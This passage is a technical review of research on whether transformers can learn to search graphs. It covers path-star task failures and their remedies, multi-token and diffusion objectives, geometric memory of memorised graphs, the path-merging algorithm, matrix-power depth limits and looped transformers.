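Frydenlund reproduced the failure with a six-layer transformer and then changed the prompt. When each arm's edges stayed in order and the goal came before the graph, the transformer learned the task in all 11 runs for every number of arms from two to five. However, the model can solve this version by finding the goal in the list and looking back a fixed number of places, so its success is weak evidence that it can search.

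No decoder-only transformer succeeded when the edges were shuffled. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, each position can use information only from earlier positions. The edge 8→2 may come before or after 2→7 in the list, so the network needs a different rule for each order. An encoder-decoder transformer, which processes the whole prompt in both directions before generating output, sometimes learned the task with teacher forcing. It did best on graphs with three arms, where it succeeded in 5 of 11 runs.

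The encoder-decoder succeeded only when the training data repeated each graph with different goals. In the original data, almost every graph appears with a single goal, so a network can overfit to coincidences between the goal and other labels, with or without teacher forcing.

Frydenlund's second paper on the task, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reports success with decoder-only transformers and shuffled edges. These small networks saw new graphs throughout training. They still failed the basic task, but several separate changes made it learnable:

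- hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes
- naming a random node on the arm as the goal during training
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on plain arms

A network can learn the task even when the cheat is fully available, as it is with random goals and mixed lengths. Frydenlund argues that the successful changes all work by breaking the task into smaller versions of itself. If the goal is only one step beyond the first node, a single backward lookup finds the answer. The network can then learn to do two lookups, then three. In the original task, the network never has to solve these smaller problems. Frydenlund calls this "adulteration", meaning that excess supervision spoils the useful part.

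Frydenlund also doubts that planning makes the task hard. In one experiment, the network first had to list every arm's first and last nodes in pairs. This doesn't require choosing an arm, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The networks could identify the first nodes but couldn't match them with the ends of their arms, so the obstacle was evidently reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges.

All of these remedies became less reliable as the graphs grew, and the largest settings tried were five arms and 15 nodes per arm. Under the original data settings, random goals worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

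In a published *FAQ* on the original paper, Nagarajan accepts part of this reply, agreeing that a model trained on mixed path lengths should solve the problem because varied lengths provide the stepwise supervision that the fixed-length task lacks. But Nagarajan maintains that the original result shows how training can waste supervision already present in the data.

*The Depth Ceiling* trains each model on a single arm length, rather than a mix, and asks only for the first node. A small transformer learned arms with three nodes beyond the centre but failed at four. This is consistent with the complete failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because their shortest arms had four nodes beyond the centre, though the paper presents the results as contradictory. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only test with examples in the prompt,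 reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off. The pass criterion is lenient, since a model passes a given length if it detectably beats guessing for at least one number of arms.

Language models fine-tuned on five-node arms could handle arms of up to eight nodes at test time, although models trained directly on arms of six to eight nodes never beat chance. So models could carry out the procedure at lengths where they couldn't learn it. Models trained to write out the backward trace solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

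More data also helps if the model is trained to predict the prompt too. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained decoder-only transformers on up to 50 million graphs without repeating any. The transformers that had to predict both the graph description and the path became nearly perfect in most settings, while those that had to predict only the path failed to converge. It isn't clear why predicting randomly ordered edges helps so much, but ordinary pretraining also trains models to predict every token.

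### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token prediction is a milder change than teacherless training. The model still sees the revealed answer during training, but extra output layers predict tokens further ahead. In use, it still writes one token at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Predicting one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% at every dataset size tested.

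They then replaced the star with a binary tree, which branches at every intermediate node. Knowing the previous node no longer determines the next one, so the cheat doesn't work. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's account predicts. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so its advantage can't come only from blocking the cheat.

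Huang and colleagues explain the rest of the advantage with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer on two arms of three nodes. The extra output reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the goal, which teaches that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to it. In next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, and neither layer learns its part. They also saw similar backward attention in an eight-layer transformer on five arms of five nodes, a case the proof doesn't cover.

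One extra token is not always enough. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, compared several objectives on 300,000 training graphs with 30 possible labels. Their own objective, token-order prediction, has the model rank tokens by how soon they will appear, without having to predict which token is at each position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs.

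| Objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next four tokens, DeepSeek's version | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Next token and token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scores of 0.1% are far below what a network would get by choosing an arm at random and following it, so those networks hadn't even learned to follow an arm. The low scores may be due to poor optimisation as much as to any limit of the next-token objective.

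Token-order prediction closely resembles a ranking objective that Frydenlund had already used successfully on the task. Ranking may work well because the model learns that the goal is coming without having to predict its exact position, which is what makes distant tokens so hard to predict.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) supervises the network's internal activity instead. A small auxiliary network receives the transformer's final-layer activity at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the activity at the next position. This requires the transformer to keep information about what will come later. With the original 200,000 examples and 100 labels, the method solved nearly 100% of the graphs at all three sizes tested (two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven). Each rival objective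 failed on at least one size. In these tests, the auxiliary network predicted far enough ahead to reach the goal from the centre, but a fixed prediction distance wouldn't always be long enough for ordinary text.

### Diffusion models and the order of writing

Diffusion language models start with a masked answer and fill it in over several rounds, beginning with the positions they are most confident about instead of going left to right. Trainin and colleagues found that these models filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. They needed far fewer training examples than decoder-only transformers, and the gap widened as the graphs grew.

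The diffusion models' advantage comes from the order in which they fill in the nodes. When the task asked only for the first node, they needed about as many examples as the decoder-only transformers, because they had no later nodes to fill in first. Trainin and colleagues therefore conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient way around the problem rather than learning to look ahead. They also built a graph with branches near both ends and a named node in the middle, so that working backward from the goal would no longer be easy. The diffusion model learned to start in the middle and work outward in both directions.

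The method fails if the model fills in too many nodes at once. With eight nodes per round on two arms of 20 nodes, average accuracy per node fell from almost 100% to 36%. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports a related problem with models that write an answer in blocks from left to right. These models must fill in the first block before they can use the later nodes, so they end up guessing the first node. Training was unstable even without blocks. Of eight runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, some learned the task and others stalled.

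### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure could affect story-writing. A novelist may have to invent a character's secret before writing the betrayal that it later explains. A model trained on finished novels could learn to fit the explanation to the earlier chapters, and never learn to invent the secret first. It would then write arbitrary betrayals and contrived explanations. They didn't test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation. In their one experiment outside graphs, on adding three-digit numbers, teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, though ordinary training didn't fail completely.

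Ordinary text is probably less vulnerable. Nagarajan's *FAQ* acknowledges that the striking failure requires paths without branches, whereas language branches constantly. Text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, and that kind of mixture made the path-star task learnable.

Results from language modelling also suggest that next-token training harms general performance only modestly, if at all. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%. In Zuhri and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, token-order prediction beat next-token training on seven of nine tests, while multi-token prediction did worse on seven of nine. Yet multi-token prediction can solve path-star graphs that next-token training cannot, so success on the task is a poor guide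 to general ability.

Next-token training can therefore teach planning, but the path-star results support the narrower claim that it is inefficient when the beginning of an answer depends on the end. Huang and colleagues found a large difference on one such task, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every logical condition holds. Models trained to predict the next token solved 10.4% of these problems, while those trained to predict seven tokens ahead solved 87.5%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that also seems to require planning, the gain was only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

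## Finding paths in a graph the model has memorised

In the path-star task, each prompt contains a new graph. The model can instead memorise a single graph during training. The prompt then names a goal, and sometimes a start, and the model has to find the route from its weights. Transformers can do this on graphs with tens of thousands of nodes, apparently without following the route edge by edge.

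### Navigating by closeness to the goal

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on a single directed acyclic graph with 200 nodes. The training data contained every edge, along with all the paths between some pairs of nodes. The researchers then tested the models on pairs not in the training data, asking whether a path led from one node to the other. The models were considerably more accurate when they wrote out a path before answering, especially when the training paths were short. The researchers suggest that short training paths forced the models to join pieces of different paths, which is easier one step at a time.

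A path the model writes can fail because it uses an edge that doesn't exist or because it ends at the wrong node. During training, the model first learned to avoid nonexistent edges, and it began to end paths at the right node only from about step 200.

To find out how the model chose its steps, the researchers trained a version with a single attention layer. This version attended almost entirely to the goal and the current node. The researchers imitated the model with a simple rule that adds a vector (a list of numbers) for the goal to one for the current node, then moves to the node whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, so it is large when long vectors point in similar directions. On 500 unseen pairs, the rule scored 99.8% and the trained model scored 99.6%.

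The goal's vector tended to have larger dot products with the vectors of nodes nearer the goal. In effect, the model moves to whichever neighbour seems closest to the goal. It explores no branches and doesn't work out the rest of the route before taking the first step. This explains why it tended to take short paths.

### Joining paths from training

To choose the right neighbour, a model needs to know which nodes lead to the goal. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, asked how much of this knowledge training provides. (They are a different group from the two led by other Wangs in earlier sections.) They describe path finding with two tables. The adjacency table $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge exists, and the reachability table $R$ has a 1 wherever any path exists. From a current node $i$, with goal $t$, a correct next node $k$ satisfies

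$$A_{(i,k)} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{(t,k)} = 1$$

They prove that a one-layer transformer can hold both tables if its embeddings have about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. They then analyse what a simplified transformer learns from example paths. At current node $i$, with target $t$, it scores each possible next node $k$ by adding a weight for the pair $(i,k)$ to a weight for the pair $(t,k)$. The first weight comes to reflect the edges in the training data. The second comes to reflect only observed reachability, meaning that $k$ appeared after the start of some training path to $t$. If $k$ never appeared there, training on paths to $t$ keeps lowering the second weight, even if $k$ really leads to $t$.

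Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3, 3→4→5 and 1→6, and the model must find a path from 1 to 5. The correct first step is 2, but no training path to 5 contains 2. Training therefore favours 2 no more than 6, which is a dead end.

Full transformers showed the same weakness on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Overall accuracy was high when the embeddings were long enough for the graph. In most cases, accuracy was much lower on pairs that required joining several training paths, even with six layers. In the one-layer models that the researchers examined, the weights for true but unobserved reachability were almost the same as those for unreachable nodes.

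### One large graph, learned edge by edge

Nagarajan, who helped design the original path-star task, later worked on a version in which the model memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*). All the examples come from one fixed path-star graph with up to 10,000 arms. In some, the model is given a node and must name an adjacent one, and these examples cover every edge in both directions. In others, it is given the leaf at the end of an arm and must produce the path to it from the centre, but these cover only 75% of the arms. The test uses the remaining leaves, so the model has seen every edge on their arms but never a path along them.

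A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model both succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Their accuracy on unseen arms reached 100% in the best cases and was far above chance in the others. With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

The researchers then trained the models to predict only the first node after the centre, which removes any help from the later nodes. Networks trained this way could only guess when the graph was in the prompt, but models that had memorised the graph still learned to predict the correct first node on paths of 6 to 10 hops. They don't seem to have learned by working backward from the leaf, either. A model that did so should learn the last nodes of the path first, but in training on full paths, accuracy on the nodes improved in no particular order.

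This is stronger evidence than the earlier navigation results. In the experiments by Khona and colleagues, training and test paths overlapped, and short paths could have prepared the model for longer ones. The arms of a path-star graph, by contrast, share only the centre and all have the same length. The models also scored above chance on a harder graph in which every node along the way branches in two, but they did much worse there when the test used whole branches from the centre that no training path had entered.

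### Associative and geometric memory

The usual picture of how a network stores facts makes this success hard to explain. In associative memory, each node $u$ has an arbitrary embedding $\Phi(u)$, and a separate table of weights $W$ records the edges. The score for $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ is

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W \approx \sum_{(a,b)\in E} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. If the embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, the score is high for pairs joined by an edge and close to zero for all others. The embeddings themselves contain no information about the graph. To get from a leaf to the first node of its arm, the model has to look up the leaf's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on. Learning such a chain from the final answer alone should be extremely hard, for the reasons Bachmann and Nagarajan gave for the original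 task.

In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves store the graph. In the simplest version there is no table, and the score is just

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

Training arranges the embeddings so that this dot product reflects how close two nodes are over many hops, including pairs that never appeared together.

A star with centre C and two arms, C–A1–A2–A3 and C–B1–B2–B3, has seven nodes that form a line from A3 through C to B3. Suppose the nodes lie in that order on a half circle, 30 degrees apart, and each node's embedding is an arrow of length 1 from the middle of the circle to the node. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them. Here are the scores for the leaf A3.

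| Node | Hops from A3 | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| B1 | 4 | 0 | −0.50 |

The first step from the centre goes to either A1 or B1. The associative scores are equal, so the model has to look up A2 first and then A1. The geometric scores differ, so a single comparison gives A1. On a ten-hop arm, the same comparison would replace nine lookups. Graphs with more arms need more dimensions, but the same method works if the nodes of each arm lie close together.

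Geometric memory may also explain why Wang and colleagues found so little ability to join paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the cause was the training data, which consisted of paths without separate practice on edges. That may not be enough to explain it, because in a ten-node test the simplified transformer was trained on every edge as a one-step path and still learned only observed reachability. However, it had a separate weight for every pair of nodes, so nothing it learned about one pair could carry over to another. In geometric memory, all pairs share the same embeddings, so moving one node changes its distance to every other.

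### Evidence from the embeddings

In the large path-star graphs, the embedding of each leaf was closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms, even for arms that the model had never been trained on as paths.

The researchers also froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the transformer as before. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model had not learned the path-star task, although in principle it could have learned to chain lookups or built a geometry in a later layer. Trainable embeddings therefore seem to be necessary, at least at this scale. A more direct test of how the model uses them would be to move one leaf's embedding towards another arm and check whether the answer changes to match.

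### Why not a lookup table?

A lookup table would fit the training edges equally well, so something other than fit must lead the model to learn the geometry instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible causes and rejected all of them.

One possible explanation for the geometry is that practice on paths forces the model to learn distances. But the geometry also appeared in models trained only on edges. When the researchers then trained such a model to name the first node, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms, but its accuracy soon fell. Training on edges had evidently taught it much of what it needed for this task.

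Limited capacity does not seem to explain why the network learns a geometry rather than a table of edges. Earlier theory suggests that a layer of the width used can store around 160,000 associations, enough for the graphs it was given. Networks with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer, which could only store edges associatively, also memorised every edge of several tiny graphs. With the embeddings unfrozen, the same networks developed a geometry, even without weight decay or dropout, which both discourage memorisation.

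The geometry isn't easier to find than an associative solution, either. On the tiny graphs, wide networks reached an associative solution within two training steps, while the geometry took 100 or more to appear. This delay resembles grokking.

Finally, training might favour whichever solution is more compact, as in the grokking study's explanation of its two-stage circuit. But here the geometric embedding is no more compact than a lookup table. For a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges, the table takes about $|E|\log_2|V|$ bits. The embedding takes $|V|\,m\log_2\Delta$ bits, where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\Delta$ is the number of distinct positions along each. For a cycle of 15 nodes embedded in two dimensions, that is roughly 59 bits for the table and 87 for the embedding. The two solutions are nearly equal when compared by the size of their weights.

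The researchers acknowledge that these controls rule out only the simple version of each explanation. The tests of capacity and speed used tiny graphs. Training settings also matter, since a network trained with larger initial embeddings and a low learning rate memorised a cycle purely as a lookup table.

### Node2Vec and the leading eigenvectors

To study the geometry by itself, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the layers that could hold a table. This left a version of Node2Vec, an older method that gives each node of a graph a vector so that neighbours have similar vectors. Its geometries were cleaner than the transformers' and matched the leading eigenvectors of the graph.

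An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers, one per node, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For an undirected graph with adjacency table $A$, eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1 and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$A^\ell = \sum_i \lambda_i^{\,\ell}\, e_i e_i^\top$$

The table $A^\ell$ counts the routes of exactly $\ell$ steps between each pair of nodes. If two eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the first counts 1,024 times as much as the second after ten steps. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe how the graph connects over long distances. A model that keeps them and drops the rest has turned a list of single edges into information about the whole graph. (The paper uses the graph Laplacian, a related table that also accounts for the number of edges at each node. It ignores the first eigenvector, which is nearly the same for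 every node.)

For a cycle, the next two eigenvectors arrange the nodes in a circle. The Node2Vec model learned this two-dimensional arrangement even though it had 100 dimensions available. Earlier theories assumed that such models keep only the leading eigenvectors because they have too few dimensions for the others or are restricted in some other way. The researchers propose that training shrinks every component of the embeddings, but shrinks the leading ones least and stops shrinking them first. They saw this happen on small graphs, but their partial proof assumes that the eigenvectors don't change during training.

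This account doesn't explain why a transformer learns a geometry rather than a table, because the Node2Vec model couldn't have learned a table. The researchers conjecture that transformers have the same tendency but mix it with some associative memory, which would make their geometries less tidy. In some networks, neighbouring nodes are far apart and nodes two hops apart are close together. The dot product is then a poor measure of distance, although the embeddings still encode the graph.

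### Graphs without a geometry

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found that perfect memorisation often produces no geometry. They trained transformers to name a neighbour of each node in graphs of 16 to 150 nodes, then compared the distances between the network's internal representations of nodes with the number of hops between those nodes. On graphs of 60 nodes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.63 for small-world graphs (which combine local links with a few random long ones), 0.33 for graphs with three edges per node, and 0.04 for chains and cycles.

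A geometry may emerge only when nodes differ enough in their connections. In a chain or cycle, nearly every node has exactly one successor, so the model can predict it without representing where the node lies in the graph.

The figure for cycles is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main experiment used one-way edges. In a one-way cycle of 60 nodes, the node behind the current one is 59 hops away, but a perfect circle would place the two side by side. The correlation would therefore be zero even if the model had learned a perfect circle. This objection doesn't apply to chains, and Reddy and colleagues report the same overall pattern with edges in both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did find circles, but their results on cycles depended on the initial embeddings and the learning rate, so training settings may explain the disagreement. Neither paper supports the claim that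 networks always memorise graphs geometrically.

On the large path-star graphs, models also needed training on edges in both directions to succeed. Those that saw only edges pointing away from the centre failed, probably because of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns to produce B from A often can't produce A from B. Models trained on tiny graphs developed a geometry from edges in one direction alone, so it isn't clear whether the reversed edges help a model to form the geometry or to use it.

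Geometric retrieval is also approximate. In the half-circle example, A3 and A1 have a fairly high score even though no edge joins them. A model that relies on such scores may output false links between entities whose embeddings are close. Correcting one fact could also change the model's answers about others, because moving an embedding changes its distance to all the others.

All these experiments used small or medium-sized models and symbolic graphs in which each node is a single token. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know whether the result carries over to ordinary text, where names span several tokens and sentences express the same relation in many ways.

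### What a correct answer implies

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without following the hops, even when the test uses the usual safeguard of excluding pairs that may have appeared together in training. The leaf and the first node of an unseen arm never appear in the same example, yet the model can match them with one comparison. During training, the edges of the intermediate nodes drew the arm's embeddings together, so the model may not need to recall those nodes when it answers.

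A written path doesn't prove that a model searched for it either. The one-layer model of Khona and colleagues writes every node on the route, but at each step it only picks a neighbour that seems close to the goal.

Geometry is a less likely explanation for how a model answers questions about particular relations. Closeness can show which arm a leaf belongs to, but it can't distinguish someone's mother's birthplace from their father's if both are equally near. It would be even less useful for finding where a given pair of relations leads in the random graph of the grokking study, which has so many edges that almost every entity is within three hops of every other.

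Replacing the bridge entity inside the network, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas, can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model compares the start and the goal directly, the replacement should have little effect on the answer.

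## Small transformers trained to search graphs

Saparov and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to search graphs. They trained small models on hundreds of millions of examples, with a new graph in every prompt because a model that has memorised a graph may not need to search it. With unlimited purpose-built data, they hoped to estimate the best a transformer could do.

### Naming the next node

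Each prompt lists the edges of a directed acyclic graph in random order and names a start and a goal. The model answers with the next node on a path to the goal. In the earlier five-edge example, the answer for the route from 5 to 6 is 3. If several paths lead to the goal, the next node on any of them counts as correct.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks couldn't learn to give this kind of one-node answer on star graphs of a fixed size. Saparov and colleagues' main model had only six layers, with one attention head in each, but it had two advantages. Every position could attend to the whole prompt, including later tokens, and the model was trained on 883 million graphs of varying sizes, with up to 41 nodes.

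The model's success depended on how the researchers generated its training graphs. Their simplest method, the naive distribution, arranges the nodes in a line and gives each node one to four random parents from those to its left. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur. A model can therefore answer nearly every training example by checking the first step or two from the start. The model trained on these graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, which appeared only rarely in its training data.

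For the balanced distribution, a program first picks the lookahead, with each value up to 20 equally likely. It builds a chain of that length from the start to the goal, then adds at least one wrong branch that is just as long or one step longer. At this point the start is the only node with no incoming edge, and a model could exploit such patterns, so the program also adds a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with random edges to and from the existing ones.

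The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of every type. A model trained on star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. When the researchers replaced the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training went similarly.

Saparov and colleagues attribute the success of training on balanced graphs to the removal of shortcuts. Frydenlund suspects that the mixture of lookaheads matters more, because examples with short lookaheads are smaller versions of the harder ones. The balanced graphs differ from the naive ones in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

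When the researchers trained the model only on lookaheads up to 12, it could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing larger. The algorithm it learned helps explain this limit.

### Merging paths

To recover this algorithm, the researchers analysed one prompt at a time. They set each attention weight to zero, or raised it to the largest value in its row, and recorded which changes made the model less confident in its answer. In the earlier layers, they also looked for changes that disrupted the important attention operations in the last layer. This gave them a list of the operations that contributed to the answer.

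They then used activation patching to find what information each operation used. They replaced one node's label with a label that wasn't in the graph, or blanked out one position, and checked which operations became stronger or weaker. For example, if replacing the label 5 changes an operation, it must be using information about node 5. They linked the operations from layer to layer to get a computation graph for the prompt.

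In these computation graphs, each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, attention finds a node at the edge of this set and adds that node's own set to it. Saparov and colleagues call this the path-merging algorithm. The algorithm works as follows on the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9.

| After layer | Set at node 1 | Set at node 3 | Set at node 5 | Steps reached from node 1 |
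|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 8 |

The first layer only reads the edges. In layer 2, node 1 adds the set stored at node 2, which contains nodes 2 and 3, to its own. In layer 3 it adds the set at node 3, and in layer 4 the set at node 5. The reach doubles with each layer after the first, so $k$ layers can cover up to $2^{k-1}$ steps. When the start has several outgoing edges, the model only needs to find a neighbour whose set contains the goal. The algorithm also works in reverse, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it.

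Breadth-first search would need eight rounds to get from node 1 to node 9. Path merging needs only four layers because it searches from every node at once, so each layer can reuse the results of earlier searches from other nodes.

The researchers looked for this pattern in 2,000 new prompts. They counted a prompt as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every node on the correct path to the final position. Path merging explained almost all the prompts in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. This is good evidence that the trained models rely heavily on merging. But the researchers discarded operations that didn't fit the expected types, so other methods may contribute too. The test also covers only the nodes on the correct path, which makes it weaker evidence that the model searches from every node.

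Six layers could cover 32 steps if every layer made the largest possible merge, but the trained models often made smaller ones. For example, if the set at node 1 contains nodes 1, 2 and 3, the model might merge it with the set at node 2, which extends it to node 4, when merging with the set at node 3 would extend it to node 5. When no training example has a lookahead above 12, training doesn't reward merges larger than those examples require. The model can therefore learn merges that are large enough for 14 steps but not for 15.

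Transformers also learn algorithms other than path merging for such problems. *Spectral Journey* (2025) studied transformers that predict shortest paths in undirected graphs. These transformers learned something closer to a map, in which distances between edges indicate which way to go. The map correlates with the eigenvectors of the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph.

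### Powers of the adjacency matrix

Ye and colleagues study a related task, in which the model receives the whole adjacency matrix of an undirected graph and has to predict which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. Their proof that $L$ layers can handle graphs of diameter up to $3^L$ uses matrix powers. They put a 1 in every diagonal entry of the adjacency matrix $A$, so that a route can stay at the same node for a step. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is then nonzero exactly when they are at most $k$ steps apart. Here is the row for node 1 in a long chain.

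| Matrix | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 | To node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^3$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

One layer of the simplified transformer can go directly from $A$ to $A^3$, because attention multiplies its input by itself twice:

$$(A A^\top)\,A = A^3$$

The product in brackets compares every pair of rows, and it is nonzero for nodes that are neighbours or share a neighbour, which are at most two steps apart. For each node, attention then collects the rows of all the nodes within two steps, which extends the reach to three steps. The next layer does the same with $A^3$ and produces $A^9$. Each layer triples the reach, whereas path merging only doubles it by joining one set to another at its edge.

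The limit is exact for models with non-negative weights. Every such $L$-layer model makes a mistake on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. Trained models also followed the limit closely, although their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9 steps.

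Training doesn't always lead a model to use this capacity. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though the ends of each chain are only nine steps apart.

The researchers trace the failure to training graphs that exceed the model's limit. A two-layer model can't detect a connection by multiplying matrices if the path between two nodes is longer than nine steps. It can reduce its error on these graphs by predicting that nodes with many edges are connected, which is often true in random graphs. Unconnected pairs of nodes discourage this shortcut, because it wrongly predicts that they are connected. The model learns the shortcut anyway if too many of the connected graphs exceed the limit. When the researchers removed those graphs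 from training, the same kind of transformer solved the two-chain test. Including a small share of them did no harm.

Training also fails if the graphs are too easy. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models, whose diameter limit is 3, on graphs with eight nodes. Models trained on diameters up to 3 did best on separate chains. Those trained on diameters up to 4 struggled with both chain lengths tested, while those trained only on diameters up to 2 solved the shorter chains but not the longer ones.

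Saparov and colleagues' model fits the same pattern. It had enough layers to search 32 steps but learned to search only slightly further than its training required. Adding layers raises the limit on how far a model can search, but the model also needs training graphs hard enough to require those layers.

The figure of $3^L$ doesn't carry over directly to a model that reads a list of edges. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer for edge lists whose lookahead is $1 + 2^{k-3}$ for $k \ge 3$ layers, or 9 for six layers. This is only what their construction achieves, and Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model, which has no causal mask, learned to handle a lookahead of 20.

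### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer can run more loops in use than in training, so it could search further than its training examples required. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested this by training models on reachability questions of one to five hops and then giving them longer ones. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at six hops and was at chance from eight hops onwards. The looped model solved questions of up to eight hops. Another looped design, which determines when to stop looping, solved six-hop questions but was at chance from eight hops onwards.

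More loops can also make the answers worse. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a looped version of the matrix method for three loops on chains of four nodes. It then solved chains of 16 nodes perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. Three loops already cover 27 steps, more than the 15 between the ends of a 16-node chain, but they leave the scores for distant pairs too low to count as connections.

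To explain the failure with too many loops, they prove that the model's output after $t$ loops is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\bigl(P^{3^t} - E\bigr)$$

where $P$ is a version of the adjacency matrix whose rows add up to 1, and $E$ is a matrix that gives every pair the same score. Training sets $\gamma$ slightly below 1, because information has not fully spread through the graph by the last training loop, and shrinking the unfinished result reduces the average error. The shrinkage builds up quickly. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the factor in front of the brackets is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. By then the scores are nearly the same for every pair, and the model starts to report connections that don't exist.

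Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can make learning harder. From one starting point, models trained with up to four loops learned the task, while those trained with six or eight hardly improved.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that the loops of a looped transformer do not each take one step through the graph. In their graphs, every node has one outgoing edge, and the model has to name the node eight steps from the start. There are no branches, so the model has to follow a path but not search for one. The researchers trained a two-layer block that runs for six or eight loops, scoring only the final answer, and then decoded the model's prediction after each loop.

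With eight loops, some of the walks advanced mostly one node per loop and others mostly two. With six loops to cover eight steps, the model moved at an irregular pace. In both cases the prediction stayed at the answer after reaching it, even if the researchers ran more loops.

They could also control the next step without changing the block's weights. They trained a linear layer to adjust the model's internal state after it had found the answer, then ran the block once more. One version of the layer moved the prediction one node further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. Another version moved it two nodes further in 98.2% of cases. The layer adjusts each position separately, so it can't look up edges itself and must be selecting between operations the block has already learned.

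To check how this selection works, the researchers copied attention patterns from two-step runs into one-step runs. The share of two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, so the choice of step depends largely on where the block attends. Control weakened when they applied the one-step layer three times in a row, with only 56.3% of the predictions correct.

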